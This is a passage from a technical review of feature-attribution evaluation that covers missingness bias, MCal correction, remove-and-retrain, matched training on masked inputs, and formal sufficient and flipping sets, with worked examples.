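Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. A vision transformer classified brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and slides of breast tissue (BreakHis), with black patches covering the masked parts of each image. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered medical exam questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, with a placeholder replacing each removed word. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, classified records from three tables of medical data, with average values replacing the removed ones.

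They compared MCal with five other repairs:

- *Replacement* used the average pixel color for images, deleted the words from text, and filled tables with averages.
- *Retraining* fine-tuned the model on inputs with each feature masked half the time.
- *Architecture* made the transformers ignore masked parts and used XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values.
- *Temperature* divided all the logits by one number.
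- *Vector scaling* adjusted each logit separately.

The table gives the missingness bias D, averaged over masking levels for MCal. Lower is better.

| Data | No repair | Replacement | Retraining | Architecture | Temperature | Vector scaling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.0088 |
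| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.157 | 0.0948 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.781 | 0.113 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography | 0.106 | 0.0702 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.0034 |

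Sridhar and colleagues got the lowest bias with MCal on seven of the eight datasets, but retraining did better on the brain scans. Surprisingly, the architectural changes helped the transformer only slightly on two of the image datasets and made it worse on the third, although dropping tokens had worked very well for Jain and colleagues on ImageNet. XGBoost's own handling of missing values more than doubled the bias on two of the tabular datasets.

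Some entries are hard to explain. Temperature scaling never changes the top label, so it should leave D unchanged. It does on the three tables, but on MedMCQA D rises from 0.189 to 0.781. The unrepaired and replacement versions of the tables both use average values, yet their results differ by up to 0.042. Different random masks might account for the smaller gaps. In any case, MCal's lead over retraining on PhysioNet, 0.0050 to 0.0056, is too small to matter.

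MCal also had an advantage in the comparison with retraining because it used a separate correction for every masking level, while retraining produced one model for all levels. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal correction usually does worse than retraining. In longer training runs on tabular data, neither method was consistently better.

#### Why low bias is not enough

MCal's training objective pushes D strongly toward a low value. Let sₖ be the corrected score for class k on a masked input, and let cₖ be 1 if the model gave the clean input that label and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to the offset bₖ is the average of sₖ − cₖ. This is zero at the minimum, so the average corrected score for each class equals that class's share of the clean predictions. This holds on the training data even if the logits carry little or no information about the individual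 scan. A low D still isn't guaranteed, because D counts top labels instead of averaging scores.

Accuracy is better evidence than the number of tumor labels, because a correction could restore the right number but assign the labels to the wrong scans. On the brain scans, MedQA and PhysioNet, accuracy with MCal was similar to or better than the original model's at all masking levels. Where accuracy improved, the logits for masked inputs must still have contained information about the correct class that the original model's top label did not reflect. This supports the researchers' view that missingness bias is often a superficial distortion of the output.

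The evidence for better explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues kept only the features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and measured how far the output for the predicted class fell. It fell less with MCal. But MCal learns to reproduce the clean label from masked inputs, so we would expect a smaller fall even if the ranking were no better. The reported falls reach about 10, so they must be differences in logits. A correction that only shrank the logits would also make the falls smaller.

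Sridhar and colleagues also applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini on selected MedQA questions. In one question, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance and "suprapubic" lost some. The new ranking looks more medically plausible, but they acknowledge that its faithfulness needs further testing.

### Whether the corrected model is still the same model

To keep explanations consistent with the original model, Decker and colleagues require that any correction of its outputs produce scores containing as much information about the true class as the original ones. ReCalX meets this condition.

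Preserving information does not by itself guarantee that a correction keeps the same label. Swapping the scores for "tumor" and "healthy" would preserve all the information but reverse every answer. MCal's correction loses no information from the logits if W is invertible, because z can then be recovered from R(z), but unlike ReCalX it can change the label. In an illustration by Sridhar and colleagues, a masked scan goes from 70 percent "healthy" to 60 percent "tumor".

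MCal's corrected score can be read as an approximation of the probability that the original model labels the full scan "tumor", given its logits for the masked scan. It therefore resembles the average over plausible replacements, except that it is based on the logits instead of the visible pixels. Minimizing the training loss would give this probability if the correction were flexible enough, but MCal's affine correction only approximates it.

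That quantity is useful, but it differs from what the original model returns. It can also hide the model's reliance on the masked region. When a mask covers the tumor, "healthy" is a sensible answer, yet the training target is still "tumor". The target is the same whether a flip came from the black patches or from the missing tumor, so the correction may reduce both kinds of flip. An explanation made with MCal describes the original model combined with a correction, and anyone presenting it should say so. The uncorrected flip is still real behavior of the original model on the masked scan.

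### Blank values that favor one class

Averages over a whole dataset can also hide a bias that affects only some classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, studied this in four collections of recordings, using two kinds of network and five ways of ranking readings by importance. They replaced readings step by step, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. The degradation score is

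DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ),

where Lᵢ and Mᵢ are the predicted class's scores after i steps, starting with the least and the most important readings respectively. A good ranking gives a high value, a random one gives about zero, and a reversed one gives a negative value.

For one network on the FordB recordings, scores for one class stayed close to zero with every replacement tested, while scores for the other class varied widely. The replacements that worked best on average often had the largest gaps between classes.

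To expose such gaps, the researchers subtract a penalty from the average. With two classes that score a and b, the penalty is half the difference between them. If the classes are the same size, the result is

(a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2 = min(a, b),

which is just the score of the worse class. For a ResNet on the FordA recordings, with zeros as the filling and occlusion as the ranking method, the average was 0.130 and the adjusted score 0.005. The two classes must therefore have scored about 0.255 and 0.005. The average described neither of them.

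Baer and colleagues suspect that classifiers learn to associate certain values with certain classes. Their results fit this explanation but do not test it directly. If they are right, blanking part of a walking window from the wristband would flip the label to "standing", while blanking part of a standing window would only add more flat signal and leave the label unchanged. An explanation of a "standing" label would then show no segment as important, even if the model relied on one.

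The effect also appears in very simple data. In a follow-up, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, hid the same pattern in random noise for both classes, making it stronger or longer in one. In one dataset, the pattern was a rising line that reached 1 in the weak class and 2 in the strong class. The classes were equally common, and the fillings and the number of replaced readings were the same. With occlusion as the ranking method and zeros as the filling, the degradation scores were:

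| Network | Weak class | Strong class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.336 | 0.085 |
| InceptionTime | 0.027 | 0.627 |

Both networks were more than 90 percent accurate, but the class that barely responded differed between them. The effect therefore depends on what each network has learned as well as on the data and the blank value.

The researchers also knew where each pattern was, so they could check whether the rankings located it. The rankings did better on this test for the stronger or longer class in seven of eight datasets, but better on the degradation score for the other class in six of eight. The two tests can disagree without either being wrong, because a network may detect only the start and end of a pattern. A faithful ranking would then miss most of the readings in between.

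Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each class and trying several fillings that push predictions toward different classes. In a window labeled standing, filling a segment with movement from a walking recording could change the label, but the added steps could cause the flip, rather than the loss of the original segment.

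## Training the model on the same transformations

A better filling makes a variant more like the inputs the model was trained on. Matched training instead adds such variants to the training data, so that a blanked window is no longer a new kind of input. Huang and colleagues require this for every transformation in their prediction pool. Researchers disagree about why matched training is needed, and it changes the model that the explanation describes.

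### The argument for matching

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made the argument about a common test of explanations, which removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far accuracy falls. The argument has four steps:

1. Machine-learning models assume that the inputs they classify resemble their training data.
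2. Pictures with pixels removed do not resemble it.
3. Accuracy on these pictures can therefore fall because the missing pixels held information about the class, or because the model handles an unfamiliar kind of picture badly.
4. The test yields only the total fall in accuracy, which does not show how much each cause contributed.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the model must train on images altered in the same way as the test images. Any remaining drop in accuracy should then come from the information lost in the alteration.

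In their ImageNet experiment, replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average color reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on pictures altered this way reached 63.53 percent, so the pictures still contained most of the information needed for the task.

Unfamiliarity may not have caused the whole difference of 63 points. The ordinary network may rely on fine texture, which scattered holes destroy, while the new networks may have learned to recognize objects from isolated pixels. If so, the holes removed information that the ordinary network relied on, even though another network could classify the images without it.

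Hooker and colleagues turned the idea into a benchmark called remove-and-retrain. It ranks the pixels of every training and test picture by importance, replaces a share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average color, and trains five networks from scratch on the modified pictures. A better explanation should make accuracy fall further. Three widely used methods did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse.

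#### A check that supports a different conclusion

They also checked the benchmark on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the class. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

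The early fall was probably an accurate description of the original model, although Hooker and colleagues treat it as an error that retraining corrects. In their formula, all 16 features contain a share of the same random noise. A linear model can use a feature made only of noise to subtract that noise from a feature that also contains the signal. The model then relies on the noise feature, even though it carries no information about the class on its own. Removing that feature disrupts the subtraction, but a retrained model can cancel the noise using the remaining features. Retraining correctly identified the features that contain information about the class, but the original model may have used others.

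### Why one model's response may still mislead

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the claim that the cause of a changed prediction is ambiguous. They argue that, for a given trained model, the cause is clearly the replacement of features. Training on inputs with replaced features might have led to a different prediction, but it would also have produced a different model.

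This reply is right about the replacement as a whole, but it leaves open whether the lost content or the new filling mattered.

Hase and colleagues still recommend matched training, for what they consider a stronger reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On an unfamiliar input, the output also depends on factors the explanation isn't meant to cover, such as the model's random initial weights. They call an explanation based on such outputs "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys something other than what readers expect.

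Their example uses the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with BERT's mask token, a special symbol for a missing word, and measures the change in the score. Since every input is one word long, every replacement leaves only the mask token. Fine-tuning never included that input, so its score depends largely on the starting weights and the training settings.

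Suppose a model gives "wonderful" a score of 0.95 for "positive" and gives the mask token 0.90, so the word seems to contribute 0.05. A second model, trained from different starting weights, might also give "wonderful" 0.95 but give the mask token 0.20, so the same word seems to contribute 0.75. The two models give every real word the same score. Their explanations differ only because they score the mask token differently, and neither model was trained to classify it.

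The argument is convincing for this extreme case, but it is less clear how much the starting weights matter when most of a long text stays visible. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies of each model but did not report how closely explanations from different copies agreed, which would have tested their argument directly.

### Training on texts with missing words

Their remedy is to add a second copy of every text to each training batch. The copy keeps the correct label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words.

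Training examples can keep their original labels even when blanking a word appears to reverse the meaning. Blanking "not" in "not good" leaves a blank in front of "good", and the model can learn that the missing word might have been "not". Training on random blanks rewards a model for estimating the probability of each class given the visible words, so ideally it gives a less confident score when "not" is blanked.

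The table gives the accuracy of BERT on six tasks, using the best of ten models for each.

| Task | Ordinary training | Matched training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 85.84% | 85.08% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 74.16% | 73.76% |
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 89.66% | 89.72% |
| Evidence Inference (findings of medical trials) | 58.81% | 57.35% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.89% | 92.43% |
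| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.96% | 67.76% |

Matched training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with randomly removed words. It also made the choice of filling much less important. With ordinary training, a BERT model for film reviews scored up to 10.45 points higher when the mask token replaced the missing words than when zeros did. After matched training on SNLI, the differences between fillings almost disappeared, although a 2.23-point difference remained when 80 percent of the words were missing.

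Matched training also changed the scores that researchers use to judge explanations. One such score is the drop in a model's confidence after removing the words that an explanation ranks highest. For LIME, this drop shrank from 52.0 to 36.3 points on BoolQ and from 33.9 to 22.1 on FEVER. Hase and colleagues argue that the higher scores without matched training were partly an artifact, because unfamiliar inputs can more easily push a model's confidence to an extreme. However, the retrained models may also have learned to use more of the text, so that removing a few words actually affected their predictions less.

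The training copies also did not exactly match the test inputs. They kept at most half of the words, but three of the four settings in this test kept 80 to 95 percent. The training copies lost words at random, whereas explanation methods choose which words to remove. Hase and colleagues tried training on words chosen by an explanation method, but this took a lot of computation, and the method's choices could change with every update to the model.

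Later results on text are mixed. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa in a similar way and found no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. But similar retraining slightly increased the missingness bias of Sridhar and colleagues' Llama model on MedQA, so training on variants does not guarantee that the model will learn to handle them.

### Training on pictures with one missing patch

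In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) use a much milder form of matching. They divide each ImageNet picture into 16 patches and fine-tune an existing network for 30 rounds. In half of the training pictures, they set one randomly chosen patch to zero, which is the average color after the usual rescaling.

They then judge explanations with a deletion score. For each test picture, they delete each patch in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls. They also add up the importance that an explanation assigns to each patch. The deletion score is the rank correlation between the logit drops and the importance totals, averaged over all test pictures. A score of 1 means that both put the patches in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

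Training and testing both use pictures with either no patch or one patch missing, in the same proportions, so the transformations match exactly. Researchers can also use the same fine-tuned network to compare any number of explanation methods, whereas remove-and-retrain needs new networks for each method.

Training the model on the same transformations changed which method scored higher. On the original ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, scored 0.342, and the best version of Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference picture and the real one, scored 0.261. After fine-tuning, Integrated Gradients scored 0.255 and Grad-CAM scored 0.236. The overall ranking of methods stayed mostly the same, with a correlation of 0.89 between the rankings before and after fine-tuning.

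#### Two readings of a 12-point gain

To check whether the networks had learned to handle missing patches, the researchers deleted the patch whose removal was most damaging from each picture. A picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly no matter which patch was missing.

| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Worst patch missing, before | Worst patch missing, after |
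|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.9% | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 46.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4% | 82.7% | 57.9% | 64.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 64.2% | 68.4% | 47.4% | 55.2% |

For the ResNet-50, the gap between clean pictures and pictures without their worst patch shrank from 34 to 23 points. Hesse and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the loss of important information. The 12 points that the network gained are harder to interpret. Unfamiliar gray squares may have caused the errors that training removed, in which case the network still uses much the same evidence as before. Or the network may have learned to use other evidence, such as a bird's tail when its head is missing.

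Three comparisons suggest that fine-tuning left the network largely the same. The scores for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The Grad-CAM maps differed by 0.047 for the first pair and 0.193 for the second. A few randomly chosen internal features responded most strongly to nearly the same pictures before and after fine-tuning. Hesse and colleagues call this a strong sign that the network still uses very similar features.

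That is reasonable for the typical picture, but an average can hide large changes in a minority. If the scores changed by 0.4 for 12 percent of pictures and not at all for the rest, the average difference would be 0.048. A different architecture is also a lenient comparison. A better one would be a ResNet-50 trained for another 30 rounds on unaltered pictures, particularly because accuracy on clean pictures rose too.

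If the network recovers the original label for an altered picture, that is also weak evidence that it reached the label the same way it did for the unaltered one. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the network can recover the label through internal features that were irrelevant to the unaltered picture.

Photographs in which a natural object hides the same part could help distinguish between the two readings. If the original network fails when a gray square covers a bird's head but succeeds when a branch hides it, then it could already recognize the bird from other evidence, and the square was probably the problem. If the original network fails in both cases and the fine-tuned network succeeds in both, fine-tuning taught it to use something new. Both effects probably contributed to the 12 points, but the published results do not show how much each contributed.

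### When the hole reveals the class

Hesse and colleagues deleted patches at random because, if the positions of the deleted patches depend on the class, a network trained on those pictures can learn to predict the class from the positions.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the task of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was. A retrained network can then infer the answer from the hole's position. Its accuracy stays high, so remove-and-retrain wrongly gives the explanation a poor score.

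The effect can be written in terms of mutual information. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after removal, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is all the information about the class in the altered picture, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information from the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the shape of the mask. The third could cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask is fully visible in the picture, for example when one reserved color fills the holes.

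Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from one explanation method, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full pictures.

One solution makes the holes hard to see by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, plus a little noise. With a fixed color, ranking eight explanation methods by removing the most important pixels first gave an order unrelated to the one from removing the least important first (correlation −0.01). The blended filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining nearly unnecessary for ranking the methods. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, up from 0.15 with the fixed color.

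#### Rewarding the shape of the mask

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a related fault. With half the pixels removed from photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71 percent accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28 percent when they formed a random rectangle. As an explanation, the rectangle would score far better on the benchmark, even though neither pattern uses any information about a model.

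Blurring an importance map makes its mask more solid. Song and colleagues blurred maps from several methods and got a better score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model. This may partly explain why two methods did best in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. Those two appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the picture.

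The underlying weakness of remove-and-retrain is that it measures the information left in the data. Suppose the correct label is always the first of two random bits. An explanation that always marks the first bit as important gets the best possible score, even for a faulty model that uses only the second. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes the benchmark as more informative about the dataset's key features than about a particular model.

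*F-Fidelity* (2024) tests such evaluations by adding increasing amounts of randomness to an explanation method, so that the correct order of the resulting versions is known. Its own evaluation, designed to handle unfamiliar inputs, recovered that order better than earlier evaluations did on images, text and time series.

#### Birds that can lose a part without a hole

An artificial dataset can avoid both unfamiliar inputs and masks that reveal the class. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50 species of computer-drawn birds. Each species has a different one of the 2,592 possible combinations of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a beak, the program redraws the scene without one. The background shows through, so there is no gray patch or conspicuous outline.

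The 50,000 training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a beakless bird is not new to the model. The label for each of these birds gives equal probability to every species that fits the remaining parts. For example, if two species differ only in their beaks, the correct label for a beakless bird of either species is 0.5 for each.

Such ties are rare. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, about 94 percent should still be identifiable without the beak and about 86 percent without the tail. An ideal classifier would therefore usually give the same label after any single part is removed. The fall in the logit may still show that the part mattered, but counting label changes would miss most of the model's reliance on it.

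Simple drawings provide limited evidence about photographs, but they let the researchers remove a part cleanly and know which remaining parts would be enough to identify the bird.

### Learning to do without the feature

The main drawback of matched training is that the model can learn not to use the feature being tested. The walking window from the earlier example has one step in second two and another in second five, and either step is enough to identify walking. Let x₁ and x₂ be the evidence from the two steps, each equal to 1 for walking and −1 for standing. The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training minimizes the squared difference between the score and the correct value y, also 1 or −1.

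Without blanking, any weights that add up to one fit the data perfectly, including 1 for the first step and 0 for the second. Now suppose training blanks each step independently half the time. The average squared error becomes

1 − (w₁ + w₂) + ½(w₁² + w₂²) + ½w₁w₂.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives w₁ + ½w₂ = 1 and w₂ + ½w₁ = 1, so both weights are 2/3. The table gives the score for a walking window.

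| Model | Nothing blanked | Second two blanked | Second five blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weights 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched, weights 2/3 and 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The ordinary model has no evidence left when second two is blank, but the matched model still predicts "walking" whichever step is missing. Each explanation is faithful to its own model, but the matched model's explanation does not show that the ordinary model relies entirely on second two.

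Training has this effect only on evidence that has a substitute. If only the first step were informative, its best weight would still be 1, and blanking it would still give a score of zero. The problem is therefore greatest for redundant inputs, and photographs and sensor recordings are usually redundant.

Whether this drawback matters depends on which model made the decision. Huang and colleagues use the same matched model to classify windows and to explain the results, so their explanations at least describe the model that made the decisions. But if a bank used an ordinary model to refuse an applicant, an explanation from a retrained copy may give the wrong reasons. Correcting the outputs with MCal avoids retraining, but the explanation then describes the model together with its correction.

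### How augmentation moves the boundary

Training on variants can also move the decision boundary for ordinary inputs. *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (Rajput, Feng and colleagues, 2019) studies this mathematically for linear classifiers that separate two classes without error. The margin is defined as the smallest distance from any original training example to the boundary. Without variants, a boundary can separate the classes perfectly and still touch an example, making the margin zero. Adding variants with the same labels rules out such boundaries.

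In d dimensions, it takes at least d + 1 variants to guarantee a margin above zero, which is 3,001 for the wristband's windows. Random noise is an inefficient way to get a large margin. If each variant adds noise of length r and there are N variants in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guaranteed margin is at most

r √[(2 ln N + 2 ln(1/δ)) / d].

For 3,000 dimensions, a million variants and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.11r, so noise of length 1 guarantees a margin of at most 0.11. Most of the movement is parallel to the boundary, as with noise at prediction time.

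Stronger noise can enlarge the guaranteed margin, but only up to a point. Let γ be the largest margin that any linear classifier can achieve on the original data. With a million variants in d = 3,000 dimensions, the classes almost certainly remain separable if the noise is no longer than about 10γ. Rajput and colleagues also prove, for a simple case with two original examples, that if the noise is much longer than √d · γ and there are enough variants, the classes will very probably mix so that no linear classifier can fit all the labels.

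These results cover only random noise. Masks can mix classes even when noise of the same length would not. This happened when the blanked walking windows outnumbered the standing windows nearby.

Overall accuracy can hide such damage, as it did when Kirichenko and colleagues' network labeled wheels as cars. Hesse and colleagues report only overall accuracy on ImageNet, so the ResNet-50's gain of 0.8 points on clean pictures could conceal losses in some classes. For the wristband, standing is the class to check after training on blanked windows.

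## What a flip or an unchanged prediction allows one to conclude

Suppose matched training has worked, so that a change of label reflects lost evidence and not an unfamiliar input. Huang and colleagues call a segment critical if blanking it changes the prediction, and irrelevant if the prediction stays the same. The first claim is right if "critical" has a narrow meaning, but even under these ideal conditions, an unchanged prediction does not show that the segment is irrelevant.

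### One rule applied to two models

The earlier walking window has one step in second two and another in second five. An "either-step" model predicts "walking" if it detects a step in at least one of these seconds, while a "both-steps" model predicts "walking" only if it detects a step in each. Otherwise they predict "standing". Neither model uses second eight.

| Blanked | Either-step model | Both-steps model |
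|---|---|---|
| Nothing | walking | walking |
| Second 2 | walking | standing |
| Second 5 | walking | standing |
| Seconds 2 and 5 | standing | standing |
| Second 8 | walking | walking |

For the both-steps model, the rule correctly marks seconds two and five as critical and second eight as irrelevant. For the either-step model, it marks all three as irrelevant, although seconds two and five are the only evidence the model uses. Blanking one segment at a time can't distinguish a redundant segment from an unused one. A large margin can also keep the label unchanged, as it did in the linear model.

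A flip supports a narrower conclusion than the word "critical" suggests. Blanking second five flips the both-steps model's label, but second five alone is not enough for "walking". Whether the label flips also depends on the rest of the window. If the wearer takes only one step, in second five, blanking that second flips the either-step model's label too. When the window contains both steps, blanking second five leaves that model's label unchanged, so second five appears irrelevant even though the model applies the same rule.

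### Sufficient sets and flipping sets

Research on formal explanation, which uses logic to prove statements about classifiers, has more precise terms for this. A set of segments is sufficient if keeping it intact guarantees the label, regardless of which other segments are blanked. A set is a flipping set if blanking some or all of its segments, and no others, can change the label. Either kind of set is minimal if dropping any one segment from the set makes it lose this property. Only minimal sets are informative, because the whole input is always sufficient for its own label, as *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) points out.

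*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) calls minimal sufficient sets "abductive explanations" and minimal flipping sets "contrastive explanations". The table lists both kinds for four possible models and a window with steps in seconds two, five and eight.

| The model predicts "walking" if it detects steps in | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flipping sets |
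|---|---|---|
| second 2 or 5 | {2}, {5} | {2, 5} |
| seconds 2 and 5 | {2, 5} | {2}, {5} |
| second 2, and also 5 or 8 | {2, 5}, {2, 8} | {2}, {5, 8} |
| at least two of seconds 2, 5 and 8 | {2, 5}, {2, 8}, {5, 8} | {2, 5}, {2, 8}, {5, 8} |

Each minimal flipping set contains at least one segment from every minimal sufficient set, and would no longer do so if any of its segments were removed. The same is true with the two kinds of set swapped. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues used a result from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosis to prove that this relationship, called hitting-set duality, holds in general.

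If a sufficient set is left intact, the label cannot change, so any change that flips the label must alter part of every sufficient set. Conversely, if a set of segments overlaps every minimal sufficient set, the segments outside it do not contain a complete sufficient set. Those outside segments therefore cannot guarantee the label, so some change to the segments in the set must flip the label.

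*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses minimal sufficient sets to classify individual features. A feature is necessary if it belongs to every such set, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. In the table's third model, second two is necessary, while seconds five and eight are relevant but not necessary.

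A segment is necessary exactly when blanking it alone flips the label, so one check is enough to determine necessity. Calling such a segment "critical" is correct if the word means necessary for this label in this window. If the prediction doesn't change, the segment isn't necessary, but it may still be relevant.

Irrelevance can be much harder to establish. For monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class, checking necessity is fast but checking relevance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it for every such classifier in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Proving that a feature is relevant can still be easy if one happens to find a minimal sufficient set or a minimal flipping set that contains it. Either kind is enough because, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, a feature is in some minimal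 sufficient set exactly when it is in some minimal flipping set.

#### Blanking is only one possible change

Formal methods usually let a changed feature take any possible value, whereas blanking replaces it with only one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues trained a tree-based classifier to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real 6, changing one pixel near the edge could flip the label. Some generated digits had gray pixels there, which real digits rarely had, and the classifier had learned to use this defect.

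An edge pixel in a real digit image usually has the background color already, so an occlusion test that filled it with that color would have missed the classifier's dependence on it. Whether a feature counts as necessary therefore depends on which changes the test allows.

### Searching among the subsets

A window of ten one-second segments has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of kept and blanked segments. A picture divided into 49 patches has 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion.

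Finding one minimal sufficient set takes only one check per segment. The search starts with all the segments, goes through them in turn, and drops a segment if the remaining ones are still sufficient. One pass is enough because adding segments to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. But each check must cover every possible change to the dropped segments, which usually requires a logical description of the model.

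The resulting set may not be the smallest. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a 2020 proof that finding the smallest set is NP-hard for a decision tree and even harder for a neural network.

A test that takes less computation blanks everything outside a set and runs the model once. An unchanged prediction does not guarantee that the set is sufficient in the formal sense. In Jin and colleagues' turtle picture, for example, the selected regions alone preserved the label, but restoring three other regions changed it.

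Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use the cheaper test in a method called backward selection:

1. Try blanking each remaining feature and choose the one whose loss reduces the class score least.
2. Repeat until every feature is blank.
3. Restore the features in reverse order until the score reaches a chosen threshold. The restored features are a "sufficient input subset".
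4. Blank that subset and search the remaining features for another. Stop when they can no longer reach the threshold.

One search of ten segments takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 runs. Step 4 reveals redundancy. The method would return seconds two and five as separate subsets for the either-step model, but as a single subset for the both-steps model. In a beer review that a network predicted would rate aroma highly, the method found three separate groups of words, each enough for that prediction.

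#### How common redundancy is

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues listed every minimal sufficient set for tree-based models trained on six tabular datasets. The average number per prediction ranged from 1.8 for a lending dataset to 59 for a German credit dataset. An explanation that gives only one set out of 59 is correct but very incomplete.

Photographs can contain redundant evidence too. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided ImageNet pictures into 49 patches and searched for minimal regions that kept at least 90 percent of a VGG network's original confidence. For 80 percent of the pictures, ten patches or fewer were enough. The paper gives conflicting figures for the number of such regions per picture. One table gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions with the widest search, but another reports that 79 percent of pictures had only one.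 Even so, some pictures clearly had several.

Shitole and colleagues displayed several sufficient regions together and showed the effect of removing patches from each. In a user study in *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), this display raised people's accuracy at predicting the effects of occlusion from 57 to 86 percent. Ordinary heatmaps made no significant difference, possibly because they led people to focus on a single explanation.

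Hase and colleagues found that only their own method, parallel local search, consistently beat random search given the same amount of computation. They tested several explanation methods on text, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, and measured how much confidence the model kept when only the selected words remained and how much it lost when those words were removed.

### What a Shapley value hides

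SHAP is based on Shapley values, which average over all the subsets to give one number per feature. Let v(S) be 1 if the model predicts "walking" when only the segments in S are visible, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much v rises when each step becomes visible.

| Order | Either-step model: second 2, second 5 | Both-steps model: second 2, second 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 5 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
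| 5, then 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the either-step model, whichever step appears first gets all the credit, and in the both-steps model, whichever appears last gets it. Each step's average credit is the same in both models, so Shapley values correctly show that both steps matter but not whether the model needs one of them or both.

A measure of interaction recovers the difference:

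I = v({2, 5}) − v({2}) − v({5}) + v(∅).

For the either-step model, I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which indicates that the steps are redundant. For the both-steps model, I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which means that the steps have an effect only together. If each step added a fixed amount to a score, I would be zero.

In a full window, the same calculation can compare four runs that blank neither segment, only the first, only the second, or both, with everything else left visible. With ten segments, testing each one and every pair takes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 runs, including one with nothing blanked. These runs would still miss three interchangeable steps, because blanking any two leaves the third visible.

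### Pixels that are sufficient but meaningless

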